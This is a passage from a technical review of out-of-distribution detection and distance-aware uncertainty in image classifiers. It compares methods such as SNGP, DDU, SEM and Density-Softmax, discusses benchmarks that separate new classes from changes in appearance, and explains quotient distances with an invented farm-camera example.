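| CIFAR-10, 50 layers | 95.5% | 95.0% | 0.927 | 0.976 |
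| CIFAR-10, 101 layers | 95.8% | 91.9% | 0.922 | 0.906 |
| CIFAR-10, 152 layers | 95.9% | 90.5% | 0.928 | 0.847 |
| CIFAR-100, 50 layers | 77.6% | 75.1% | 0.859 | 0.900 |
| CIFAR-100, 101 layers | 77.3% | 74.4% | 0.851 | 0.906 |
| CIFAR-100, 152 layers | 78.2% | 74.1% | 0.851 | 0.889 |

SNGP detected house numbers better in four of the six cases but was less accurate in all six, by between 0.5 and 5.4 points. The trade-off looks favorable on CIFAR-10 with 50 layers, where the error rate in ranking a house number against a familiar photograph fell from 7.3% to 2.4% and accuracy dropped by half a point. With 152 layers, SNGP was worse at detection and also less accurate.

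Benkert and colleagues attribute the decline to depth, because the bounds of successive blocks multiply and a deep network hardly constrains distances. That could explain why detection fell, but not what happened to accuracy. A constraint that weakens with depth should leave a deep network closer to an ordinary one, yet the accuracy gap between them widened. Benkert and colleagues used a cap of 3 at every depth, whereas Liu and colleagues recommend tuning the cap for each model, so poorly chosen settings for the deeper networks are a plausible cause.

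The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the cap from that of the Gaussian process. In the 18-layer network, the cap alone raised accuracy by 1.5 points, so the losses in the table may come from the new output layer, from depth, or from the combination. Benkert and colleagues also propose a competing method, which places no constraint on the output and reads uncertainty from several layers, so they had less reason to tune SNGP well.

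SNGP's results on medical scans were no better. Benkert and colleagues trained networks to recognise organs in CT images taken in one plane, then added images from another plane and measured how well uncertainty could be used to identify wrong predictions. SNGP was slightly ahead of an ordinary network when the training images came from the axial plane (0.907 against 0.906 with the coronal plane added, and 0.857 against 0.850 with the sagittal plane). It was behind by 0.015 to 0.047 in the other four combinations.

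DDU did much worse when Postels and colleagues tested it. Trained on CIFAR-10, it detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.663, while an ensemble reached 0.937. They used published code for several methods, but DDU is not on their list, so their version may have differed from the original. The gap still matters to anyone who wants to use DDU, because a result that depends on implementation details may not hold for a new camera or dataset.

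### Training time and the choice of strength

The constraint also adds computation, mainly during training. On one graphics processor, Postels and colleagues measured 1.14 milliseconds of training time per picture for an ordinary network, 2.26 for DDU, 2.47 for SNGP and 3.68 for DUQ. DUQ is slowest because its penalty depends on a gradient, which training must differentiate again. The differences at prediction time were small, with 0.36 milliseconds for the ordinary network, 0.44 for SNGP and 0.49 for DDU. A common alternative, drawing ten predictions from one network with random units switched off, took 5.17 milliseconds.

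Choosing the strength of the constraint is harder. Postels and colleagues picked the setting with the lowest loss on validation images, which resemble the training data. For DUQ they tried penalty weights from 0 to 0.5, and 0 gave the lowest loss, so the DUQ in their comparisons seems to have had no distance constraint. For SNGP and DDU they chose caps of 6 or 7 by the same procedure.

This procedure is biased against the constraint. The validation pictures contain no horses, so validation can reveal any accuracy lost to the constraint but none of the detection gained. Liu and colleagues advise keeping the smallest cap that preserves predictive performance. This avoids the bias by favouring tight caps, but it doesn't check whether the cap helps detection either.

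The farmer could instead collect pictures of a few animals outside the training set, such as horses and goats, and choose the cap that best separates them from cows and sheep. The result might not hold for deer, since Charpentier and colleagues found that the constraint's benefit varied across unfamiliar datasets. Including pictures of cows at night as examples to accept would at least show whether a cap that helps catch horses also sends pictures of ordinary cows to a person.

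## Do feature distances respond to new meaning or to new appearance?

If the farmer's validation pictures include cows at night, a badly chosen cap will produce extra calls about ordinary cows, but the farmer can't tell from the calls alone why they happened. A picture's features can lie far from the training data because the picture shows a new kind of thing or because it shows a familiar thing in an unfamiliar way, and a single distance doesn't distinguish the two cases.

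For years the standard tests did not separate new meaning from new appearance either. Researchers trained a network on one dataset, such as CIFAR-10, and took the unfamiliar pictures from another, such as a set of house numbers. House numbers are a new subject, but the pictures also differ in framing, colours and sharpness. In the farm example, this would be like testing a detector only on cows photographed by day and horses photographed at night, where a detector that responded only to darkness would reach an AUROC of 1.

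*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) describes a detector that relies on image style. They trained a small network on MNIST digits and recorded only the mean and standard deviation of each channel in its first layer. These numbers reflect contrast and texture, and contain little information about which shape a picture shows. On six unfamiliar datasets, ranging from letters to photographs of places, the style score reached AUROCs of 0.998 or more, compared with 0.888 to 0.994 for the classifier's own confidence. A high score on that test is therefore not evidence that a detector responds to new meaning.

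### New classes from the same source

Later test sets that used ImageNet's 1,000 classes as the familiar data had subtler faults. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) found that one counted "pastry dough" as unfamiliar although ImageNet has a class for dough. Another counted "basin" as unfamiliar, although many basin pictures look just like those in ImageNet's "lakeside" class. Others contained only plants and animals, or only textures, so their pictures differed from ImageNet's in appearance as well as subject.

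They built a replacement from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that the 1,000 familiar classes come from, so that both groups of pictures were collected the same way. They removed every class that contains a familiar class or falls under one. They also removed all living things, because the label hierarchy handles them inconsistently. For example, it does not place cattle under herbivores. They then discarded by hand any class that people confuse with a familiar one, such as viola and violin. The result has 31,807 images from 637 classes.

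For changes in appearance, they used three existing image sets of familiar ImageNet classes: sketches, artistic renditions such as paintings and toys, and photographs with added noise, blur and other corruptions. They ran nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks. For five of the nine detectors, the table shows the average probability that the detector rates a new-class photograph as more novel than a picture of a familiar class. Plain confidence is the highest class probability. ViM combines the class scores with the length of the part of the feature vector outside the main directions of the training features.

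| Detector | Against ordinary photographs | Against corrupted photographs | Against artistic renditions | Against sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 0.798 | 0.555 | 0.480 | 0.464 |
| Largest cosine with a class weight | 0.807 | 0.554 | 0.363 | 0.380 |
| ViM | 0.798 | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.318 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.648 | 0.436 | 0.378 | 0.307 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.593 | 0.397 | 0.369 | 0.263 |

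All nine detectors scored below 0.5 against sketches and renditions, so they usually rated a drawing of a familiar object as more novel than a photograph of an unknown one. The two detectors that rely purely on feature distance did worst against sketches. Nearest-neighbour distance to the training data was larger for the sketch than for the photograph of an unknown object about 74% of the time, and it was barely better than guessing at separating new classes from ordinary photographs.

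The same pattern appears in the false alarms. William Yang and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 75% of the new-class pictures, then counted how many correctly classified pictures it also flagged.

| Detector | Ordinary photographs | Artistic renditions | Corrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 18.0% | 41.9% | 53.6% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 59.0% | 80.2% | 91.7% |
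| Nearest-neighbour distance | 57.8% | 83.1% | 92.3% |

The classifier had labelled all of these pictures correctly, so a person who checked them would have found nothing to fix.

Renditions might simply be farther from ImageNet than the new classes are. To check, the study measured each picture's distance to its nearest ImageNet picture in the features of a separate network, trained without labels on other photographs. It divided the renditions and the new-class pictures into 100 groups each by this distance and fitted a line relating AUROC to distance. For a detector called Energy, which combines all the class scores, the intercept was between 0.850 and 0.874 for renditions and between 0.755 and 0.779 for new classes. The gap was also significant for ViM and for ReAct, which cuts off unusually large activations, but not for plain confidence. The comparison depends on the separate network's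 measure of distance, and contrastive training, which teaches a network to ignore some changes of colour, could make renditions seem closer than they are.

The paper's most vivid example is a photograph of an ostrich. At first, all the detectors rated it as more familiar than 99% of the new-class pictures. After a simple zoom, the classifier still called it an ostrich with 98% confidence, but ViM rated it as more familiar than only 61.6% of the new-class pictures, and ReAct 61.4%. The paper gives the drops as 38.4 and 39.6 percentage points, although the ranks imply 38.6 for ReAct. Ranked by plain confidence, the photograph was still more familiar than 95.3% of the new-class pictures. This single example doesn't show how often such drops happen.

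### Networks that have learned nothing

William Yang and colleagues also ran seven detectors on five networks with random weights. They reasoned that nothing can be familiar to an untrained network, so a sound detector should score 0.5 on everything. The detectors did score about 0.5 on the new-class pictures, but they flagged strongly blurred photographs as unfamiliar and treated noisy photographs and artistic renditions as more familiar than ordinary photographs.

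The argument works for detectors that use only the class scores. These scores partly measure how strongly a picture activates the network, and blur probably lowers them by removing fine detail, while noise raises them. The argument works less well for Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distance, which compare a picture's features with stored features of the training pictures. An untrained network gives these detectors a reference, much as a random projection does, so a blurred picture can be meaningfully far from the training data.

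Random features carry information about appearance and almost none about class, so any sensitivity of feature distances to new classes has to come from training. The result also supports the new test set, because the untrained networks would probably have separated its pictures from ImageNet's if the two sets had differed in sharpness or contrast.

### Grading the size of a shift

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, object to dividing pictures into familiar and unfamiliar at all. They compare the problem of drawing that line to the sorites paradox, the puzzle of how many grains one can take from a heap before it stops being a heap. For example, an "African bush elephant" is hardly new to a network trained on African elephants, even if the label is. They therefore grade each picture by how far it has shifted in meaning and in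 appearance.

Their measure uses CLIP, a network trained to give a photograph and its caption similar features. They wrote short texts that pair an object with a style, then learned a rotation of CLIP's feature vector that makes one half respond to the object and the other to the style. Since CLIP aligns text with images, the same rotation can split the features of photographs. To check the split, they classified ImageNet pictures with each half. The object half reached 67.5% accuracy, close to the full vector's 70.1%, and the style half reached 7.3%.

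For each picture in ImageNet-21K, they measured how far each half lies from ImageNet's 1,000-class data, using the tenth-nearest picture to reduce noise. They divided each distance into eight levels, giving 64 groups. They then tested how well eight detectors on a standard 50-layer network could tell each group from ordinary ImageNet pictures. They measured sensitivity as the absolute slope of the AUROC from one level to the next. The table gives the signed slope in hundredths of AUROC, for photographs and for a second set of pictures generated in 51 styles, such as papercut and film noir.

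| Detector | Photographs, meaning | Photographs, appearance | Generated, meaning | Generated, appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 5.59 | −1.95 | 2.33 | 0.23 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 3.50 | −1.98 | 2.71 | 2.91 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 6.64 | −2.18 | 3.30 | 1.71 |

On photographs, six of the eight detectors responded much more to meaning than to appearance. Nearest-neighbour distance responded most to meaning, and its AUROC rose by about 0.46 from the lowest level of meaning to the highest. Greater changes in appearance made new pictures slightly harder to detect. Long and colleagues suggest that such changes interfere with how the network extracts meaning.

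### Why the two studies disagree

Nearest-neighbour distance was thus the detector most confused by appearance in one study and the most responsive to meaning in the other. The networks are unlikely to explain this difference, because both studies used a standard 50-layer network. The studies differed far more in their pictures and comparisons.

Only 63 of the 11.6 million photographs graded by Long and colleagues combine the smallest shift in meaning with one of the three largest shifts in appearance. ImageNet-21K consists mostly of ordinary photographs, so a large shift in appearance there can mean a low-resolution or monochrome picture, whereas the other study used sketches and heavy corruption. In the generated pictures, which cover a wider range of styles, the slope for appearance turned positive for both distance-based detectors, and for Mahalanobis distance it slightly exceeded the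 slope for meaning.

William Yang and colleagues drew their new classes from the immediate neighbours of familiar ones in the label hierarchy, such as ice makers and food processors for a network trained to recognise microwaves. The new pictures also look much like ImageNet's, because they come from the same collection process. Their test therefore compares a modest change in meaning with a large change in appearance. The graded photographs compare a larger change in meaning with a smaller change in appearance, since their meaning levels run from subspecies to unrelated objects.

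The slopes also have no common unit, because there is no basis for equating one level of meaning with one level of appearance. If the researchers had divided the appearance range into four levels instead of eight, each step would have been about twice as large, and so would the slope. A steeper slope for meaning therefore does not show that features respond more to meaning in general.

The comparisons also differ between studies. Long and colleagues compared every group with ordinary ImageNet pictures, and did not test whether a familiar class in a strange style outranks a new class in a normal style. The farmer needs to know this, and the sketch comparison tests it directly. The studies also define meaning and appearance differently, because backgrounds such as a beach or snow count as meaning in the graded benchmark.

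A steep slope also doesn't make a good detector. Over all of ImageNet-21K, nearest-neighbour distance averaged an AUROC of 0.654 and plain confidence 0.680.

Together, the studies suggest that distance in a classifier's features grows with changes in both meaning and appearance, and that the larger change usually affects it more. This is the ratio Dn/Ds from the earlier calculation, but measured on real pictures and after training has reshaped the distances. The results are evidence against the idea that feature distance approximates a purely semantic distance. But none of these networks had a bi-Lipschitz constraint, and a constrained network could do better or worse.

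### Cancelling the style

If feature distance mixes meaning with style, one remedy is to measure style separately and subtract it. Jingkang Yang and colleagues proposed this in 2022, along with a test called full-spectrum detection, which penalizes a detector for flagging a familiar class whose appearance has changed.

Their score, SEM, assumes that a picture's features x consist of a meaning part and a style part that are independent, so that p(x) = p(meaning) · p(style). Dividing out the style gives

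SEM(x) = log p(x) − log p(style),

and a low value marks a picture as novel. They estimate p(x) from the network's last features and p(style) from the channel statistics of its first layer, the same ones that solved the digit test.

As an invented example, suppose the meaning part has a log density of −10 for a cow and −60 for a horse, and the style part has −5 by day and −65 at night. Adding the two parts gives −75 for the night-time cow and −65 for the daytime horse, so the cow looks more novel. Subtracting the style part leaves −10 for the cow and −60 for the horse, so the horse looks more novel, as the farmer wants.

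The tests of SEM used digits, small photographs and chest X-rays for detecting COVID-19. The X-rays with changed appearance came from other hospitals. The networks had at most 18 layers, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The table gives the average AUROC for the unfamiliar pictures that most resemble the training data.

| Task | Plain confidence | Mahalanobis distance | SEM |
|---|---|---|---|
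| Digits | 0.361 | 0.698 | 0.885 |
| Small photographs | 0.716 | 0.725 | 0.757 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.217 | 0.800 | 0.972 |

The gain was large on digits and X-rays but small on photographs. SEM did less well on very different pictures. With the X-ray network, it detected CIFAR-10 photographs with an AUROC of only 0.525, compared with 0.771 for Mahalanobis distance.

The subtraction assumes that the last layer carries the full effect of the style, so it removes too much if training has made the network partly invariant to style. Suppose only a tenth of the style's effect remains in the last layer. A horse at night then has a log density of −60 − 6.5 = −66.5, and subtracting −65 leaves −1.5. A cow by day scores −10 − 0.5 + 5 = −5.5. The horse now looks more familiar than an ordinary cow, because the subtraction raised its score by 65 and the cow's by only 5.

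This may explain SEM's results on the older kind of digit test, which has no familiar classes in changed appearance. On texture images, SEM scored 0.773 and plain confidence scored 0.993. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) also lists a score named SEM, probably the same one, which averaged 0.612 in tests with small images, against 0.916 for plain confidence.

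### Familiar classes in changed appearance, at scale

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) extended the full-spectrum test to ImageNet and about 40 methods. It added corrupted photographs, artistic renditions and a newly collected version of ImageNet's test set to the familiar pictures, and kept the unfamiliar pictures the same. For new classes similar to the familiar ones, the AUROC of plain confidence fell from 0.760 to 0.608, and most other methods also lost more than 0.1. MOS, a method that first groups the classes into broader categories, lost the least, falling from 0.729 to 0.662.

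On the ordinary version of the benchmark, nearest-neighbour distance scored 0.711 for new classes similar to the familiar ones, below plain confidence. For easier sets, such as textures and pictures of wild species, it scored 0.902, against 0.852 for plain confidence. These results fit a detector that responds strongly to appearance, although the easier sets also differ more in meaning.

Mahalanobis distance scored 0.554 on the similar classes. A variant that subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data reached 0.770 with the same network. The same subtraction also corrected the poor performance of SNGP's features in Liu and colleagues' experiment. These improvements suggest that much of the raw distance measures variation shared by all the classes.

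Training can reduce the sensitivity to appearance. AugMix, which trains on mixtures of altered copies of each picture, raised the detection score of plain confidence on the full-spectrum test from 0.608 to 0.631. It raised the score of SHE, a detector that compares a picture's features with stored patterns for each class, from 0.612 to 0.697. The gain for SHE shows that training a network to ignore changes in appearance can help a feature-based detector find new classes, which agrees with the earlier finding that contrastive detectors need some invariances. AugMix helped less consistently on the easier unfamiliar sets.

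### Newer backbones

A better feature extractor might place pictures by meaning without any correction, but Zhang and colleagues found mixed evidence for this. Two vision transformers trained only on ImageNet were about 5 points more accurate at classification than the 50-layer convolutional network, but no better at detection overall. A simple classifier on the features of DINOv2, a large network trained without labels, outperformed an ordinary classifier of the same size in every detection test, including the full-spectrum ones. CLIP, used without further training, was clearly better only on the easier sets of unfamiliar pictures.

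More recent work asks which detector suits which network, rather than which detector is best overall. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared detectors on convolutional networks and vision transformers, using CLIP distances to group unfamiliar datasets as near, middling or far. On convolutional networks, detectors based on the margin between classes did best for near datasets, and those based on feature geometry became more competitive as the shift grew. On fine-tuned transformers, the best detectors mostly measured how badly the main directions of the training features reconstruct a new picture's features. Simple probability scores were best at catching ordinary misclassifications on both types of network.

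They relate these differences to neural collapse, the tendency of a well-trained classifier to pull all the training pictures of a class towards one point. Unlike feature collapse, it concerns only training pictures that share a label. Detectors that measure distance to class centres performed better when neural collapse was stronger. A simple model could use eight measurements of collapse alone to recommend a shortlist of detectors for a network with a different architecture. Its shortlists came 55% to 80% closer to the best available detector than always using the single strongest detector did.

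They also cite an experiment in which stronger neural collapse improved the detection of unfamiliar data but worsened generalisation to it. If that holds widely, invariance within classes can help a distance-based detector, because tight clusters leave more empty space where a new class can stand out. But the results do not show whether newer backbones respond to meaning or to appearance, because three of the four distances used for the grouping compare whole CLIP image embeddings, which reflect both.

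### What should count as novel?

All these tests require a decision about which images a detector should flag. Suppose a classifier is trained only on cows and sheep. In new-class detection, the detector should flag images whose true class was not in the training set, so it should flag a horse but not a cow at night, however the classifier labels them. In failure detection, the detector should flag every image that the classifier gets wrong. This includes any horse, because the classifier has no label for horses, but it includes a cow at night only if the classifier mislabels it.

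The best detector depends on whether the goal is to find new classes or to find failures. When William Yang and colleagues scored all nine detectors on failure detection, plain confidence came first in every comparison. On a mix of ordinary and new-class photographs, it scored 0.869, against 0.659 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.550 for nearest-neighbour distance. Max-Logit, which uses the highest raw class score instead of the highest probability, was slightly better than confidence at finding new classes (0.805 against 0.798) but worse at finding failures (0.841 against 0.869).

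The AUROC for new classes is an average over familiar pictures that the network labels correctly and those it labels wrongly. For a network that labels 76% of familiar pictures correctly, as the usual 50-layer one does, plain confidence gives

0.76 × 0.869 + 0.24 × 0.547 ≈ 0.79,

and Max-Logit gives

0.76 × 0.863 + 0.24 × 0.618 ≈ 0.80.

The probability that a new-class picture looks more novel than a familiar one the network labels correctly is 0.863 with Max-Logit and 0.869 with the score it is compared to. When the network labels the familiar picture wrongly, the probabilities are 0.618 and 0.547. Max-Logit gains only by making the network's mistakes look more familiar, so it is worse at telling correct labels from wrong ones among familiar pictures (0.777 against 0.864).

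Wang and colleagues take a third position, treating new classes and changed appearance as two separate things to detect. For example, a car trained in daylight should detect that a bicycle is an unknown concept, and should also detect nightfall, because its accuracy may drop in the dark. On a 50-layer network, Max-Logit separated artistic renditions from ordinary photographs with an AUROC of 0.867, and the harder new classes with 0.751. They count the 0.867 as a success, although the same behaviour is a fault in the full-spectrum test.

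Zhang and colleagues defend the full-spectrum view by arguing that a person would not call a blurry dog unknown, and that flagging such pictures wastes a classifier's ability to generalise. The second argument is weaker when the classifier generalises poorly. Their network's accuracy was 76.2% on ordinary ImageNet pictures and 54.4% once they added the changed ones, so it must have mislabelled more than 45% of the changed pictures. Many flags on those pictures would have helped someone responsible for the labels.

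Failure detection fits the farmer's purpose best, since the farmer wants a person to look when the label is wrong. The review and driving experiments described earlier also support it, because density scores flagged changes that the classifier handled well. But failure detection makes novelty depend on the classifier. The same night-time picture can be a failure for one network and not for another, so detectors on different networks have different test sets. Failure detection also groups horses with blurred sheep, although new training data would help with the horses and a better camera with the blur.

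New-class detection suits a farmer who wants to know which animals to add to the training data, but it is hard to decide what counts as a class. William Yang and colleagues point out that a network trained to tell dogs from vehicles might just as well have learned to tell animals from vehicles, in which case a cat belongs to a known class but looks new.

### Counting the calls

Suppose, in an invented example, that the farm's cameras take 1,000 pictures in a week. Of these, 880 are ordinary daytime pictures of cows and sheep, 100 show cows and sheep at night, and 20 show animals of a new kind. The detector flags 5% of the ordinary pictures, 60% of the night-time pictures and 50% of the pictures of new animals.

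| Kind of picture | Number | Flag rate | Calls to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 880 | 5% | 44 |
| Changed in appearance | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| New in kind | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 114 |

Only 10 of the 114 calls, about one in eleven, are about a new kind of animal, and the other 10 new animals are missed. More than half of the calls are about night-time pictures. A prediction based on an older test set without night-time pictures would have been 54 calls, nearly one in five of them about a new animal.

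Using the measured flag rates of real detectors gives worse results for the same mixture. If each detector's threshold is set to catch 75% of new classes, which here means 15 animals, and the flag rate for artistic renditions is used for night pictures, plain confidence makes about 215 calls and nearest-neighbour distance about 607. These figures assume that the network labels every familiar picture correctly, because the published rates cover only correctly labelled ones.

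Whether the invented detector's 60 night-time calls are wasted depends on how many of those pictures the classifier mislabels. If it mislabels 45 of them, 55 of the 114 calls catch a wrong label (those 45 and the 10 calls about new animals), assuming that it labelled the 44 ordinary pictures correctly. If it labels all 60 correctly, only the 10 calls about new animals catch a wrong label.

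## Can the distance be redefined so that nuisance changes do not count?

More than half of the calls in that example were about night-time pictures, because nightfall moved the features a long way. The farmer could keep the rule that uncertainty grows with distance, but measure distance in a way that ignores changes that don't matter.

### The quotient distance

Let G be a set of transformations that leave the right answer alone, such as shifts of the picture. The quotient distance between x and y is the smallest distance between x and any transformed version of y:

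d_G(x, y) = min over g in G of ‖x − g(y)‖.

This distance obeys the triangle inequality if two conditions hold. First, G must be a group, meaning that it contains the transformation that does nothing, the inverse of each of its transformations, and the result of performing any two of them in sequence. Second, every g in G must preserve the original distance, so that ‖g(y) − g(z)‖ = ‖y − z‖.

To see why, let g bring y as close as possible to x, and let h bring z as close as possible to y. Performing h and then g is also in G, so

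d_G(x, z) ≤ ‖x − g(h(z))‖ ≤ ‖x − g(y)‖ + ‖g(y) − g(h(z))‖ = d_G(x, y) + d_G(y, z).

The last step uses the fact that g preserves distance. If the group is infinite, there may be no closest version. *Quantitative Bi-Lipschitz embeddings of bounded curvature manifolds and orbifolds* (2015) avoids such problems by placing extra conditions on the group.

Many useful sets of transformations fail one of the conditions. Rotations of up to 20 degrees are not a group, because two of them in a row can make 40 degrees. An upright digit is then at distance 0 from its copy at 20 degrees, and that copy is at distance 0 from the one at 40 degrees, but the upright digit and the copy at 40 degrees are some distance apart. Multiplications of all pixel values by a positive factor do form a group, but they change distances. If x = (1, 0) and y = (0, 10), scaling y towards zero brings its distance from x down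 to almost 1, while scaling x never brings it closer than 10 to y, so the result depends on which picture is scaled.

Adding the same amount to every pixel meets both conditions if we ignore the limits on pixel values. The quotient distance is then the Euclidean distance between the two pictures after subtracting each one's average brightness. Suppose that the night-time cow is 30 from the daytime cow, as before, and that removing a uniform drop in brightness leaves a quotient distance of 8. (The drop is at right angles to the remaining difference, so its length is √(30² − 8²), or about 28.9.) If the horse's picture has the same average brightness as the daytime cow's, it stays 10 away, so the nuisance change is now smaller than the change of animal, and tight bounds help. Real nightfall also turns dark areas completely black and adds camera noise, which no inverse transformation can undo,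 so the symmetry removes only part of the nuisance.

### Invariant and distance-aware at once

The proof that exact invariance contradicts the lower bound needed a positive distance between x and its transformed version. Under the quotient distance that distance is 0, so the proof no longer applies. The bi-Lipschitz condition becomes

L1 d_G(x, y) ≤ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L2 d_G(x, y).

The upper bound now requires f to be invariant to everything in G, and the lower bound requires f to give different outputs for any other pair of inputs. Subtracting the average brightness satisfies both bounds with L1 = L2 = 1.

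Shifts of a short signal show how this works and how an invariant representation can still fail. Suppose (3, 1, 0, 0) is the only training signal and G contains the four shifts that move values to the right and wrap them around at the end. The table compares the training signal with a shifted copy, a signal with different spacing and a mirror image.

| Signal | Euclidean distance | Quotient distance | Sum of values | Fourier magnitudes | Max filtering |
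|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 0, 0), training | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4, 3.2, 2, 3.2 | 10, 9 |
| (0, 3, 1, 0), shifted | 3.74 | 0 | 4 | 4, 3.2, 2, 3.2 | 10, 9 |
| (3, 0, 1, 0), new spacing | 1.41 | 1.41 | 4 | 4, 2, 4, 2 | 9, 10 |
| (3, 0, 0, 1), mirrored | 1.41 | 1.41 | 4 | 4, 3.2, 2, 3.2 | 9, 9 |

Euclidean distance ranks the shifted copy as the most unusual signal, and the quotient distance corrects this. The last three columns are invariant representations. The sum and the Fourier magnitudes are invariant to more than the shifts. The sum, which a network computes when it averages a channel over all positions, is the same for all four signals. The Fourier magnitudes, the strengths of the frequencies in the signal, are the same for the training signal and its mirror image.

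Max filtering compares a signal with a fixed template at every shift and keeps the largest inner product. With the templates (3, 1, 0, 0) and (3, 0, 1, 0), it gives different features to any two of the signals that are not shifts of each other. With the earlier variance formula and l = 1, a Gaussian process on these two features has variance 0 at the shifted copy, 0.63 at the mirror image and 0.86 at the new spacing. On the raw signals, its variance at the shifted copy would be almost 1.

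Two templates are enough for these signals, but some signals need more. *Towards a bilipschitz invariant theory* (2023) identifies max filtering as one of the two known methods that give bi-Lipschitz invariants for any finite group of rotations and reflections.

An invariant representation can distinguish all the inputs it should and still badly distort the distances between them. Derksen (2024), in *Bi-Lipschitz Quotient embedding for Euclidean Group actions on Data*, treats triangles as the same if one can be moved, turned or reflected onto the other. The three side lengths determine such a triangle completely, but they are not bi-Lipschitz. Take a triangle with base 2 and its third corner at height h above the middle of the base. Its quotient distance from the flat triangle is 0.82h, but the side lengths change by only about 0.71h². At h = 0.01 the side lengths shrink the distance by a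 factor of more than 100, and the factor grows without limit as h approaches 0. Derksen constructs a different representation with L2/L1 = √2, and reports that it is less sensitive to noise when matching a noisy triangle to a database.

For a network, a convenient route is to preserve distances first and remove the symmetry last. A convolution that wraps around at the edges is equivariant to shifts, which means that shifting its input shifts its output by the same amount. If an equivariant extractor f also satisfies the ordinary lower bound, then

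‖f(x) − g(f(y))‖ = ‖f(x) − f(g(y))‖ ≥ L1 ‖x − g(y)‖ for every g in G.

Taking the minimum over g on both sides gives the lower bound for the quotient distance with the same L1, and the upper bound carries over similarly. *Estimating the Euclidean distortion of an orbit space* (2025) gives a general lemma of this kind for groups that preserve distance. A designer could use capped residual blocks and compare two feature maps by sliding one over the other. This works only if the network never shrinks the image, because dropping every second pixel breaks both the lower bound and the equivariance to one-pixel shifts.

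### Averaging a Gaussian process over transformations

A Gaussian process can include the symmetry in its measure of similarity. In the construction that van der Wilk, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Invariances using the Marginal Likelihood*, start from, an ordinary random function g becomes an invariant function f by summing g over all transformed versions of the input. The similarity between two inputs under f is then the sum of the similarities between every version of one and every version of the other:

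k_f(x, x′) = Σ Σ k(x_a, x′_b), over all versions x_a of x and x′_b of x′.

If similarity fades quickly with distance, the best-aligned pairs dominate this sum, so the kernel acts as a soft version of the quotient distance. In the example with l = 1, the correlation between the training signal and its shifted copy is exactly 1. The correlation between the training signal and the signal with the new spacing is 0.37, almost the same as their ordinary similarity at the best alignment.

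The averaged kernel is not quite a function of the quotient distance, though. If we divide by the number of pairs, an input's variance before training is the average similarity among its own versions. This is 1 for a constant signal, because shifting doesn't change it, but only about 0.25 for (3, 1, 0, 0). Far from the training data, the variance would therefore be about four times as large for a constant signal as for an equally unfamiliar signal with a single sharp peak. Rescaling the kernel so that every input starts with the same variance fixes this.

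van der Wilk and colleagues mostly use a looser property, which they call insensitivity. Their function must not change much, with high probability, when a random transformation alters the input. The sum then runs over an arbitrary set of altered copies or becomes an average over a distribution of them, so rotations of up to 20 degrees are allowed.

### Learning the transformations

Their main contribution is a way to choose the transformations from the training data. Ordinary training cannot do this well, because a model with the right symmetry and a model without it may fit the training data equally well. They use the marginal likelihood instead, which is the probability that the model gives to the training labels after averaging over all the functions it considers possible before seeing any data. Splitting the labels into chunks gives

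p(y) = p(y₁) · p(y₂ | y₁) · p(y₃ | y₁, y₂) · …

Each factor measures how well the earlier chunks predict the next one. Suppose the first chunk contains cows that face left and the second contains cows that face right. A model that is invariant to mirror images predicts the second chunk confidently and correctly, while a model without this symmetry has to guess. If the symmetry is wrong, the model makes confident mistakes and the marginal likelihood falls.

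Calculating the marginal likelihood exactly takes too much computation, so they maximise a lower bound on its logarithm. They estimate the bound from randomly transformed copies of each picture and adjust the limits of the transformations (for example, the largest angle) by gradient ascent along with the rest of the model.

Van der Wilk and colleagues tested their method on separating odd from even MNIST digits, after rotating each digit by a random angle up to a set limit. The method recovered a limit of 90 degrees well but underestimated a limit of 180. On ordinary MNIST, the error rate was 2.15% without invariance, 2.08% with learned rotations, 1.47% with learned local distortions, and 1.35% when the method could also learn shifts, scaling and shear. On fully rotated digits, all the invariant models clearly beat the one without invariance, but fixed rotations beat learned ones. Van der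 Wilk and colleagues attribute the weaker result for learned rotations to the optimisation, because the better model also had the better bound.

These error rates were poor for MNIST even then, but the experiments were meant to show how much a simple Gaussian process gains from the right symmetry. *Last Layer Marginal Likelihood for Invariance Learning* (2021) brings the idea closer to neural networks by computing the marginal likelihood for the last layer alone. All the digits in van der Wilk and colleagues' tests came from classes seen in training, so the results don't show whether learned symmetries make it easier or harder to detect new classes.

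### Density in feature space

In the second route, the network learns from the labels which changes to ignore, without the designer specifying any transformations. The designer then measures distance only between the resulting features.

Bui and Liu (2024), in *Density-Softmax*, train a feature extractor, freeze it, and fit a normalising flow to the training features. They divide the density by its largest value on the training data, so that it is at most 1 there, and multiply every class score by this scaled density before applying softmax. They then retrain the output layer with this scaling. Suppose the scores are 4 for "cow" and 1 for "sheep". The probability of "cow" is 0.95 at a scaled density of 1 and 0.57 at 0.1, and it approaches 0.5 as the scaled density approaches 0.

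While training the extractor, they also penalise gradients whose size differs from 1, to limit how far it stretches distances. They say they cannot verify whether the limit holds. Their estimated upper bounds on the stretch factor were about 4.5 million without the penalty and 2.8 million with it. The table shows how much the parts of the method contributed for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The last column is the average gap between confidence and accuracy on corrupted pictures.

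| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy, corrupted | Calibration error, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 96.0% | 76.1% | 0.153 |
| Density-Softmax without the penalty | 96.1% | 77.0% | 0.086 |
| Density-Softmax | 96.0% | 79.2% | 0.060 |
| SNGP | 96.0% | 78.5% | 0.078 |
| Deep ensemble | 96.6% | 77.9% | 0.087 |

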